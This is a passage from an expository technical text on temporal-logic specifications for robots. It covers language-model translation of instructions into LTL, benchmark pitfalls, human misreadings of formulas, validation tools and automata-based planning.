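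Translation can also lose part of the task. In an example from English and colleagues, "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" becomes F(red_room ∧ F green_room). Unless green_room refers to the box's position, a robot can satisfy this formula by driving through both rooms without touching the box. The formula that let the delivery robot leave its parcel at A had the same problem.

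### Choosing answers instead of writing text

In constrained decoding, a model still writes the formula token by token. The translator that Schön and colleagues built at ETH Zürich instead uses a classifier, a model that reads text and picks answers from a list. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether there is a place to visit, which place, whether there is a place to avoid, and which place. A fixed program then turns the answers into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. Every combination of answers gives a valid formula.

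Running the model once per question would be slow, since the mobile robot's catalogue has 76 questions with fixed answers, plus others about the places and objects in the instruction. So a version of the model was trained to read the instruction once and answer all the questions together.

A catalogue of questions can't cover every way of nesting one requirement inside another. A second version therefore builds the formula from the outside in. Take "whenever you are at street 5, avoid parking lot 2 until you reach house 4". The first pass picks G and the second picks →. The third puts street_5 on the left of the arrow and U on the right. The fourth fills the two sides of U with ¬ and house_4, and the fifth puts parking_lot_2 after ¬. The result is

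G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

A wrong choice in an early pass carries over to everything below it.

Schön and colleagues tested both versions. The version with fixed questions handled the 678 instructions to the mobile robot, which included names of places and objects that the system didn't know in advance, and the 599 commands for the mine rover. The version that builds formulas from the outside in handled 1,992 sentences about colours, which required formulas whose structure appeared nowhere in the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas.

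| Translator | New names | New formula structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 small local models, prompted only | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| ETH classifier (fixed questions; outside-in for new structures) | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, in the cloud | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in the cloud | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |

The cloud models did best throughout without fine-tuning, though their prompts included rules and examples. The classifier's advantage over them is that it runs on the robot. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, the fixed-question version took about 0.9 seconds per instruction on the first test and 1.3 seconds on the rover commands, compared with 2.2 and 6.4 seconds for the fine-tuned Qwen model. The outside-in version was slower than Qwen on the sentences about colours, taking 7.5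 seconds compared with 1.9.

In the first test, nearly all of the fixed-question version's errors were wrong answers, not gaps in the catalogue. The system could express 99.4% of the intended formulas and got about 80.5% of those right, and its overall accuracy is the product of the two. The rover result is harder to generalise because the catalogue covers every rover command by construction, and a language model, not a miner, worded the test commands. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that instructions written by people are scarce.

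### Catching errors before anyone uses the formula

Software can catch some bad translations without a correct formula to compare them with. LTLGuard, for example, checks whether a set of translated requirements can all hold together. It uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a trace on which a formula is true. If there is none, the solver returns a smaller set of requirements that conflict on their own.

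Andresel and colleagues gave the toolchain three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. It translated them as

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

and the solver correctly found a conflict. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model produced G ¬request, meaning that nobody ever makes a request. The solver found a conflict again, this time between that formula and F request, which pointed to the mistranslation. But this was partly luck. Without the third requirement, the remaining two formulas would have been consistent and the wrong one would have passed.

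*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares several translations of the same sentence. It converts each candidate into an automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, and uses the automata to find traces on which the candidates disagree. Take "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", with a and b for the two places. One candidate might be F(a ∧ F G b), and another might add ¬b U a, which forbids visiting the second place before the first. The trace {b}, {a}, {b}, {b} and so on satisfies the first candidate and violates the second. Judging whether this trip is acceptable is much easier than judging the two formulas. A judging step compares such traces with the sentence, and the language models revise their candidates until they agree or reach a round limit.

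Saha and colleagues report a gain of 8 to 18 percentage points over the previous best system on benchmarks without ambiguous sentences. However, comparing candidate formulas cannot reveal a misreading they all share, because no trace would distinguish them.

### What a correct translation means

Most of these scores count a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula written in advance, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. A program can decide this for LTL by checking that no trace satisfies one formula but not the other. The output ¬F parking_lot_2 ∧ F street_5 therefore counts as correct when the reference is F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. A formula that is wrong on only one unusual trace gets no credit, the same as a formula that is completely wrong.

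This is a good test of whether two formulas mean the same thing. It's a test of whether the translation captured the speaker's intention only if the reference did. Andresel and colleagues give several examples where that is doubtful:

- "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" had the reference G F safe, which requires the system to return to safety forever. The model wrote F safe, which is arguably closer to the sentence.
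- "After p, always q" had the reference G(p → G q). The model wrote G(p → X G q), in which q starts one step later.
- "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" had the reference G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which applies when either one fails. Many readers would apply it only when both fail.

In the third case, LTLGuard matched the reference when its store of examples contained a nearly identical sentence with the same reading. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with that example, the output changed to match. So part of what they measured was whether the system shared the conventions of the people who wrote the reference formulas. On 36 difficult sentences, it scored 75.0% with the overlapping examples in its store and 50.0% without them. Accepting other reasonable readings raised the second figure to 63.9%. (The highest score on these sentences, 86.1%, came from an earlier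 tool whose users corrected its translations.)

Saha and colleagues checked four commonly used datasets. In two of them, 60 sentences, or 31%, had a strict and a loose reading with different formulas, and the reference formulas consistently followed the loose one. For example, the reference formula for the sentence about AP1 and AP2 allows an early visit to AP2 despite the word "first". A system can learn that preference by training on the dataset but has to guess if it has only the sentence. In a third dataset, 76% of the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

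Repetition in the datasets also helps to explain the highest scores. Trained on 2,000 examples, GraFT translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of instructions correctly on three datasets. But one of these datasets has only 39 different formulas for its 2,130 different sentences, and the largest has 188 formulas for 11,153 sentences. When English and colleagues trained GraFT on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, it scored 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which one they held out.

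Real rules are also much longer than benchmark instructions. Saha and colleagues gave four language models a benchmark of robot instructions, which average 9 words, and sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273. The models produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the robot instructions and 25.0% of the legal sections. After refinement, the system's formulas met a necessary condition for correctness in 89 of the 106 legal sections that the researchers reviewed. Those formulas could still be wrong, and there were no reference formulas to check them against.

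### Where the figure of 25 to 34% comes from

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language were semantically correct. Scores on robot instructions exceed 90%, but they measure a different task.

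The review took its figures from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests translation into PDDL rather than temporal logic. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes a planning problem by listing the facts that hold at the start and those that must hold at the end. A separate program then finds the plan. To translate a description of blocks on a table, a model has to write down which block is on which, which blocks have nothing on top, whether the robot's hand is empty, and so on. Without examples or further training, 24.8% of the PDDL problems GPT-4o wrote were correct. The best model after training on the task, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

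The length of these descriptions makes the test hard. About four fifths of the problems in the dataset contain more than 40 facts, and one wrong fact can make the whole problem wrong. A model that got each fact right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 30% of 40-fact problems right. It would get a five-part formula right about 86% of the time.

The errors weren't independent, however. According to Zuo and colleagues, a significant portion came from models that declared a type for each object, as many published PDDL problems do, although the versions in the test have no types. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this mistake. So the low scores partly reflect a habit of notation and are weaker evidence of whether the models understood the description. They also come from 2024 models and don't measure the error rate of current ones.

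Dantas and colleagues say that leading models write valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but they give no comparable overall figure for correct ones. They say no study has shown an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. They rate the evidence for seven of their nine principal claims as very low in certainty because each of the seven rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings. The figure of 24.8% to 34.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model gets an LTL formula wrong. The scores above 99% are no better as estimates for a new robot with new users, since GraFT's score fell as low as 21.2% on unfamiliar data.

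In Planetarium, a planner could solve 94.4% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% were correct. In most cases, the planner would have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem without an error message. Likewise, a planner or verifier given a wrong but satisfiable LTL formula will return a result for the wrong goal without reporting an error.

### Learning a formula from demonstrations

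People can sometimes show what they want more easily than they can say it. Given recordings of the task done acceptably, a program can search for a formula that all of them satisfy.

The simplest method starts with a template with an unknown number. For keeping a distance from people, the template is G(d − c ≥ 0), where d is the distance to the nearest person and c is unknown. The program sets c to the smallest distance recorded in any demonstration. If the closest approach was 1.3 m, then c = 1.3. This is the strictest rule of this form that all the demonstrations satisfy, and the demonstration with the closest approach satisfies it with a robustness of exactly zero.

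When a template has two unknown numbers, there may be no single strictest rule. Suppose the template is "get within r metres of the 5 m mark in the first T seconds", or F_[0,T](r − |x − 5| ≥ 0). The corridor robot was 1 m from the mark after 4 seconds and 0.4 m from it after 5. The run therefore satisfies the template with T = 4 and r = 1, and also with T = 5 and r = 0.4. The first rule is stricter about time and the second about distance, and we can't tell from the recording which to prefer.

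The more serious problem is that acceptable examples don't rule out more permissive rules. If every demonstration stays at least 1.3 m from people, the required distance could be 1.3 m, or it could be 1 m and the demonstrator was cautious. There could also be no required distance, and people happened to stand well away from the route. All three possibilities are consistent with every recorded run, and more recordings of the same kind can't rule out the two looser ones.

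To choose among them, one has to assume something about how the demonstrator behaves. Bayesian inference makes this assumption explicit. It starts with a probability for each possible rule (the prior) and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the demonstrations under that rule. It then scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the updated probabilities.

Suppose the demonstrator passes people five times, and the closest distance on each pass is equally likely to be anything from the permitted minimum to 3 m, the most the corridor allows. The probability density for one pass is 1/3 with no rule, 1/2 with a 1 m rule and 1/1.7 with a 1.3 m rule. If all five passes are at least 1.3 m away, the likelihood in each case is the density raised to the fifth power.

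| Rule | Likelihood of five passes | Updated probability, equal priors | Updated probability, priors of 30%, 60% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.004 | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| At least 1 m | 0.031 | 29.5% | 69.4% |
| At least 1.3 m | 0.070 | 66.6% | 26.1% |

Stricter rules gain because they concentrate probability on the behaviour that occurred. With equal priors, 1.3 m is more probable than 1 m after five passes. But 1 m is a rounder number and someone is more likely to have chosen it, so the last column gives it a higher prior. With that prior, 1 m is more probable after the same five passes, and it would take twelve such passes for 1.3 m to overtake it.

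The assumption about the demonstrator matters even more. Suppose the floor has a marked lane 1.3 m from where people stand, and the demonstrator just follows it. Then all three rules predict the same recordings, so their likelihoods are equal and their probabilities stay at the priors, however many recordings there are.

In 2018, Ankit Shah and colleagues used Bayesian inference to infer temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations. They built the candidate formulas from conditions that must always hold, goals that must eventually come true, and constraints on the order of the goals. One of their tests was setting a dinner table. Demonstrations can leave it unclear whether an order is required. If three demonstrators all put the plate down before the fork, the order may be a requirement, since all three would do so only one time in eight if each chose at random. But if people usually start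 with the plate out of habit, the agreement is weak evidence of a rule.

A rejected example can settle more than many acceptable ones. If the robot passes someone at 1.1 m and the teacher says this was too close, that rules out both a 1 m rule and no rule at all, and the threshold must be above 1.1 m and at most 1.3 m. The teacher has to give the reason, because a rejection alone might have been about the robot's speed.

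## Checking that the formula says what was meant

Someone has to check that a formula describes the intended task, whether an expert, a language model or a learning program produced it. A planner or verifier can't do this, because it takes the formula as given. Careful reading may not be enough even for a one-line formula. In experiments, people often misread such formulas, including people who know temporal logic from their own research.

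### Short formulas that mislead

As noted earlier, F(a ∧ F b) is easy to misread because it lets the robot visit B before A. The position of "not" is also easy to get wrong. G ¬w requires the robot to stay off the wet floor at every step, but ¬G w, which has the same three symbols, requires only one dry step. The delivery robot that drove down the wet lane started on dry floor, so its trace satisfies ¬G w.

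The response pattern G(request → F reply) allows more than it appears to. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false, so if no request ever comes, the formula is true whatever the system does. Logicians call this vacuous truth. One reply can serve any number of earlier requests, so a system that ignores 99 requests and replies once after the hundredth has met the requirement for all of them. The formula also allows replies that nobody requested.

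"Until" is hard to formalize because the English word has two uses. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two sentences about a robot. If the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it may still stay there afterwards. If its motor is always on until the robot reaches the destination, the natural reading is that the motor stops on arrival. The operator `U` has only the first meaning. The formula `on U dest` allows the motor to keep running at the destination, and a writer who wants it to stop has to write `on U (¬on ∧ dest)`.

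### What students and researchers get wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic. The team then ran four surveys over two years, three with students of an applied logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers who had met LTL before. In the first survey, students wrote questions for one another. The later surveys reused the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings, so their error rates probably overstate how often people get an average formula wrong.

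*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) added surveys of other students and of people connected with a research symposium on LTL over finite traces. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for some groups. The questions differed between surveys, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Respondents | Putting a formula into English | Writing a formula for a sentence |
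|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 11 logic students, reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes in writing than in reading. The most common writing mistake was to leave out "always". One sentence required that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that, which is G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)). Without the G, the formula applies only at the first step. The same mistake in a robot's charging rule would give low_battery → F at_charger, which has no effect on a robot that starts with a full battery.

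People also misread the correct version of the blinking formula. Several said that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 believed that x U y can hold even if y never happens, which is true of weak until but not of U. Some thought that x has to stop when y starts. Others expected F G red to mean that the light stays on from the first time it comes on. But F G allows earlier interruptions. For example, F G at_charger lets a robot stop at the charger, leave, and come back later to stay.

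A frequent mistake was to put an extra operator inside an "until", as in (G red) U ¬red. A trace on which the light is off at the first step satisfies this formula, because the first part of an "until" doesn't have to hold if the second part is already true. Greenman and colleagues, who were studying such mistakes, wrongly call the formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no trace makes it true.

Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. The patrol pattern G F p and the settle pattern F G p differ on infinite traces, but on a finite trace both require only that p be true at the last step. A robot whose run ends can therefore satisfy the patrol requirement G F kitchen by visiting the kitchen once, at the last step. When Greenman and colleagues asked which equations between LTL formulas hold on finite traces, the symposium group answered 21% of the questions wrongly, while students taking a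 course on finite-trace logic got only 7% wrong. Sustained teaching seems to help, but the students had just had a lecture on the subject, and the symposium group had received only the survey's instructions.

Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, argues that part of the problem may lie in English, based on the wrong formulas in the surveys of the 29 researchers and the 11 students. The same English sentence can describe a single event or a habit. "The door will open when you approach" can refer to one visit or every visit, and a writer who has one visit in mind omits "always" from the formula. Gordon attributes 8 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 10 of the students' 25 to this confusion.

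"And" causes a similar problem, because it often means "and then", as in "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset". A correct formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state" is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). One researcher left out the X. Because G ("always") includes the present, that version requires the light to be on and off at the same step.

Gordon could attribute 12 of the 15 mistakes by researchers and 12 of the 25 by students to these and two related effects. The fit is suggestive, but Gordon classified the mistakes alone and after the fact, and a careless mistake can look exactly like a linguistic one. If the explanation is right, training should cover the ambiguities of English as well as the operators.

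### Approving a specification

Someone validating a specification has to decide whether it allows any unacceptable behavior. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested people's ability to do this with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who don't move. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and had to say whether every plan that satisfies the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed losing plans.

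The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. They averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across participants. Random guessing among the three answers would average about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have averaged 50%.

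The average participant thus scored lower than someone would by approving every specification, although that strategy would catch none of the bad ones. Most judgments were correct on valid specifications but wrong on specifications that allowed blue to lose, which are the ones validation is meant to catch. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped after finding one plan that wins, when they should have looked for one that loses.

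Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 most familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

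Participants had to read a specification, work out its consequences in a new game, and search all the allowed plans in their heads. A program that knew the rules could have done the search, so the 45% shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well people understand STL. It's still a fair warning about validation, because no program can do that search when part of what counts as acceptable exists only in somebody's mind.

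*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, in which learners work on problems themselves instead of only reading or listening, helps people judge whether specifications are valid. It compared no active learning, active learning, and active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three conditions did not differ significantly, so the improvement over the first experiment can't be credited to active learning. If half the specifications were again valid, approving all of them would have scored 50%.

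### Are formal specifications interpretable?

Researchers often present temporal logic as a way to make autonomous systems understandable. In work on learning LTL formulas from data, Raha and colleagues (2022) wrote that such formulas are typically easy for people to interpret and therefore useful as explanations. They cited the logic's simple syntax, which has no variables, and the fact that a formula's meaning is built from the meanings of its parts.

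There is a good case for this view. Every symbol in a formula has a defined meaning, while a neural network has many parameters with no individual meaning. Two specialists who disagree about a formula can settle the question by checking the definitions. Specialists also read formulas reasonably well. The 29 researchers translated 85% of the formulas into acceptable English, even though the questions were chosen for their difficulty, and the symposium group judged 92% of the traces in its survey correctly. Restricted English can also help. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested the requirements language HanforPL in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language* and found that people understood its commonly used patterns well.

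Siu and colleagues argue against the claim that formal specifications are interpretable. Of the 25 papers they collected from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, three cited relevant social science, and none tested the claim on people other than the authors. They also cite older research on Z, another formal language, which found that trained computer scientists did not always reason logically about specifications and fell back on the habits of ordinary language. Henkel and colleagues, despite their favourable results, warn that people's intuitive reading of a pattern doesn't always match its formal meaning.

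The two sides partly mean different things by "interpretable." The evidence supports the claim that a specialist with enough time can work out what a formula requires, though the error rate should worry anyone who relies on a single reader. Both STL experiments count against the claim that an operator can read the formula and know what the robot might do. A safety argument that rests on a person having approved the specification needs that second claim.

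Siu and colleagues recommend training people to find cases that break the rules, as auditors do, rather than giving up on formal specifications as a way to understand a system. They also suggest showing example runs beside a specification, and asking people which of several specifications is right, because people asked whether a single one is valid tend to approve it.

### Helping people read and write

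Patterns have the best experimental support among the ways to make specifications easier to write. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) compared LTL, a language for processing streams of events, and a catalogue of patterns for compliance rules in a controlled experiment with 215 participants. Overall, specifications written with the patterns were more often correct. The more advanced participants did about equally well with the patterns and the event language, so it was mainly beginners who did better with the patterns than with that language.

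Small changes to notation can also matter. In the second survey, some students misunderstood the operator X, which their software called "after", a word that can mean any later time in everyday English. The team renamed it "next_state" for the fourth survey, and understanding appeared to improve. The findings have led to changes in Alloy, the modelling language behind that software.

There is less evidence for checking formulas with pictures. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. They also had language models explain, phrase by phrase, how each formula follows from the requirement. They measured the accuracy of six models' translations, so their case for the drawings and explanations rests on argument. The explanations need particular caution because a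 model that has misread the requirement may explain its wrong formula fluently, and in the capture-the-flag experiment English text did not help people spot bad specifications.

STL Debugger is a tool for writing STL formulas, plotting their meaning and generating example signals. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using it while turning a standard for automated driving into formulas. The researchers would write a formula, compare the examples with what they had intended, and revise it. They report that the tool helped them even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is their own account, not a measured effect, but it fits the survey results, in which specialists also made many mistakes.

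The LTL Tutor, a free website described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025), drills people on the mistakes in the catalogue. Each wrong answer choice corresponds to a known misconception, and a learner who picks one sees a trace that shows how it differs from the right answer. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor explains the learner's most likely misconception and chooses later questions to target it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly, and the most common mistake was again misunderstanding where "always" applies. That percentage doesn't show whether people learned, because the tutor keeps targeting each learner's weak points.

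### What a program can check by itself

Some mistakes can be detected without knowing what the writer meant. A specification may be unsatisfiable, meaning that no trace satisfies it, or valid, meaning that every trace does and it therefore constrains nothing. The researcher's formula for the red light, ¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red), is unsatisfiable, so a program would have rejected it at once. Someone who accidentally repeats a name and writes G(call → F call) has written a valid formula, because "eventually" includes the present.

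A program can always settle both questions. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) notes that both are PSPACE-complete. The memory needed therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but the known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. Specifications written by hand are usually short enough for this not to matter.

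These checks catch only mistakes that make a formula true on every trace or false on every trace. The formulas (G red) U ¬red and ¬G w, which requires only at least one dry step, pass both checks because each is true on some traces and false on others.

A vacuity check looks for requirements that a system meets without doing anything. Suppose a model of a robot passes verification against G(low_battery → F at_charger). The checker replaces F at_charger with false and verifies again. The new formula, G(low_battery → false), is equivalent to G ¬low_battery. If the model still passes, its battery never runs low, and the first result gave no information about charging. The engineer may have forgotten to model the battery's drain, or low_battery may depend on a sensor that never reports anything.

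The same method works on the other half of the formula. Replacing low_battery with "true" gives G F at_charger. If the model satisfies that too, the robot keeps returning to the charger whatever its battery level, and the low_battery condition does not affect the result.

A vacuous pass isn't necessarily a fault, because the rule about fires shouldn't come into play on an ordinary day. But it is a reason to test the rule separately, for example by checking whether any trace of the model contains a low battery. Adding F low_battery to the specification instead would be a mistake, since the robot would then have to run its battery down. A related problem in synthesis is that a controller able to influence the condition may satisfy the rule by keeping the condition false.

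### Choosing a formula by judging examples

Writers can check whether a formula says what they meant by comparing it with formulas that people commonly write by mistake. The LTL Tutor generates its wrong answers by altering a formula with rules that each imitate a misconception, such as deleting "always" or swapping it with "eventually". Software engineers call these altered versions mutants. A solver discards any mutant that means the same as the original, then searches for traces on which the remaining formulas disagree.

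The intended formula for "whenever someone calls, go to the caller" is G(c → F t), where c means that someone calls and t means that the agent is at the caller's place. The table shows three mutants of this formula and their truth values on three short stories, each of which ends with nothing further happening.

| Formula | Second step: a call, never answered | First step: a call, robot arrives at the second step | First step: a call, never answered |
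|---|---|---|---|
| G(c → F t), intended | false | true | false |
| c → F t, "always" missing | true | true | false |
| G(c → t), "eventually" missing | false | false | false |
| F(c → F t), "eventually" in place of "always" | true | true | true |

Anyone who understands the job will accept the middle story and reject the other two. Of the four formulas, only the intended one matches these three easy judgements, so a person can pick it out without reading any formula.

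Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK on this principle. The user describes a requirement in words, and a language model proposes several candidate formulas. PICK takes two candidates, A and B, and looks for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B and another that satisfies B ∧ ¬A. The user accepts or rejects each trace, PICK drops the candidates that conflict with the answers, and the process repeats until one is left. If none is left, PICK reports this. That result may mean that no candidate captured the requirement or that the user's own idea was unclear.

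Prasad and colleagues argue that asking someone to confirm a generated formula is unlikely to work, because laziness, trust in automation and a wish to get on with the job lead to meaningless confirmation. The approval bias in the capture-the-flag experiment supports this. They also want their design to ask few questions, since people make more mistakes as the number of questions grows.

In experiments, PICK was a significant improvement over showing people the candidate formulas themselves. One study used people with essentially no knowledge of LTL and took its candidates from answers to the surveys of misconceptions. The median participant classified 8 traces before the process finished when there were three candidates, 10 when there were seven, and 13 when there were nine. That is a modest amount of work for an important requirement, but it would add up for a specification with a hundred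 requirements.

PICK replaces one hard judgement with a series of easier ones, but people can still get those wrong. Siu and colleagues reanalysed answers from the LTL surveys and found that respondents had more trouble recognising a trace that violated a formula than one that satisfied it. Comparing a trace with one's own intention is a different task, but a similar bias there would lead people to accept traces they should reject. Saha and colleagues have language models judge the traces instead, which spares people the work but leaves out the person who knows what was intended.

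Because the method compares candidates, it may miss a misreading that they all share. Mutants help by adding candidates, but only ones based on mistakes that someone has already catalogued. A trace also shows only what its labels record, so a user would accept the trace of the delivery robot that left its parcel at A.

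## Turning a formula into a plan with automata and games

Once a formula correctly expresses the intended goal, a planner has to find behaviour that satisfies it. The planner can't test traces one by one, because even a small building allows infinitely many. The standard method, which roboticists adapted from model checking, turns the formula into a machine with a few states and then searches that machine and a map of the building together.

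### From formula to automaton

An ordinary finite automaton reads a sequence of labels one at a time, changes state according to fixed rules, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. LTL traces never end, so a Büchi automaton instead accepts a trace if a run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A program can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

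The automaton for the delivery formula F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w needs four states, each recording the part of the past that still affects whether the formula is satisfied. The table gives the next state for each label, assuming no place has two labels.

| Current state | Reads w | Reads a | Reads b | Reads no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A (start) | Wet | After A | Before A | Before A |
| After A | Wet | After A | Delivered | After A |
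| **Delivered** (accepting) | Wet | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Wet | Wet |

The dry-lane trace from the first section takes the automaton to After A, then to Delivered, where it stays. The wet-lane trace takes it to Wet, which it can't leave, so the later visit to B doesn't take it to Delivered.

### Multiplying the automaton by a map

The map is a finite set of places and the moves between them. Suppose there are four places: A, B, a dry hall and a wet passage. The hall and the passage each connect to both A and B. The robot starts in the hall, and at each step it moves to a neighbouring place or stays where it is.

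The product of the map and the automaton is a new graph whose points are pairs, each consisting of a place and an automaton state. With four of each, there are at most sixteen pairs. When the robot enters a place, the automaton reads that place's label, so one move changes both halves of the pair. (Tumova and colleagues have the automaton read the place that the robot is leaving, which delays each change by one move and leads to the same plans.) A search outwards from the start finds these pairs:

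| Moves | New pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | (hall, Before A) |
| 1 | (A, After A), (B, Before A) |
| 2 | (hall, After A), (passage, Wet) |
| 3 | **(B, Delivered)**, (A, Wet), (B, Wet) |

The pair (B, Delivered) is accepting, and the robot can return to it forever by staying at B. The search has found a lasso, a finite path that leads into a loop containing an accepting pair. Dropping the automaton states from the lasso leaves the plan, which is to go to A, go back to the hall, then go to B and stay there.

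The pairs are necessary because the right move depends on the past. The robot is in the hall twice, and it should go to A the first time and to B the second. A search of the four places alone can't distinguish the two visits.

A patrol works the same way but needs a longer loop. For G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬w, the loop runs from A through the hall to B and back. The patrol never ends, but the planner can store it as a short list of moves to repeat. Tumova and colleagues note that if any accepting run exists, one of this form does too. If the moves have travel times, a similar search can also minimise the longest gap between visits to a chosen place, such as a base station.

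The search is exhaustive, so a failure is informative. If the door from A to the hall locked behind the robot, the only way out of A would be through the water. No accepting pair would be reachable, which would prove that no plan exists on this map. (What to do then is the subject of a later section.)

### How large the automaton gets

The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. If a robot has to visit n rooms in any order, the automaton has to record which rooms the robot has already visited. There are 2ⁿ possibilities, so 10 rooms need 1,024 states and 20 rooms need more than a million. If the order is fixed, the automaton only has to record how far along the robot is, which takes n + 1 states. Tumova and colleagues say that automata are usually much smaller in practice than the worst case.

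A planner that tracks both the agent's place on the map and the automaton's state must search pairs of the two, so 100 places and 1,024 states give up to 102,400 pairs. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Efficient Automata-based Planning and Control under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this multiplication for a large part of signal temporal logic (STL). Their planner moves between combinations of the formula's conditions, such as "near the charger and far from people", instead of between places. The graph it searches is no larger than the specification automaton, but it needs a feedback controller that can carry out each move.

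### When the environment moves too

In the delivery example, only the robot moves. If something else can move, such as a door or a person, a fixed list of moves may fail. The robot then needs a strategy, which is a rule that picks its next move based on what has happened so far. Computing such a strategy from a formula is called reactive synthesis. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) traces the problem to 1965, when the logician Alonzo Church posed it for circuits.

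Reactive synthesis treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. Suppose there is now a door between the hall and B that never stays closed for two steps in a row. At each step the door opens or closes, and the robot then sees it and moves. The solver works backwards from the delivery, building a list of positions from which the robot can guarantee it. It adds a position if the robot has a move that leads to a listed position whatever the door does next.

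| Position when the robot is about to move | Robot's move | Moves to delivery, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, After A, door open | go to B | 1 |
| Hall, After A, door closed | wait | 2 |
| At A, After A, door open or closed | go to the hall | 3 |
| Hall, Before A, door open or closed | go to A | 4 |

The starting position is on the list, so the robot can always deliver within four moves. The middle column is the robot's strategy. If the solver had run out of positions to add before reaching the start, the door could have prevented the delivery forever.

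A game also limits which automata can be used. A Büchi automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if any sequence of choices works. For the settle pattern F G p, the automaton has to guess the moment after which p stays true. A planner that controls everything that happens can make this guess correct because it also chooses the future. In a game, whether the guess is right depends on what the environment does later. Solvers therefore need a deterministic automaton, in which the current state and label determine the next state, but no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for F G p. A deterministic Rabin automaton can handle the pattern because its acceptance rule can also require that certain states appear only finitely often.

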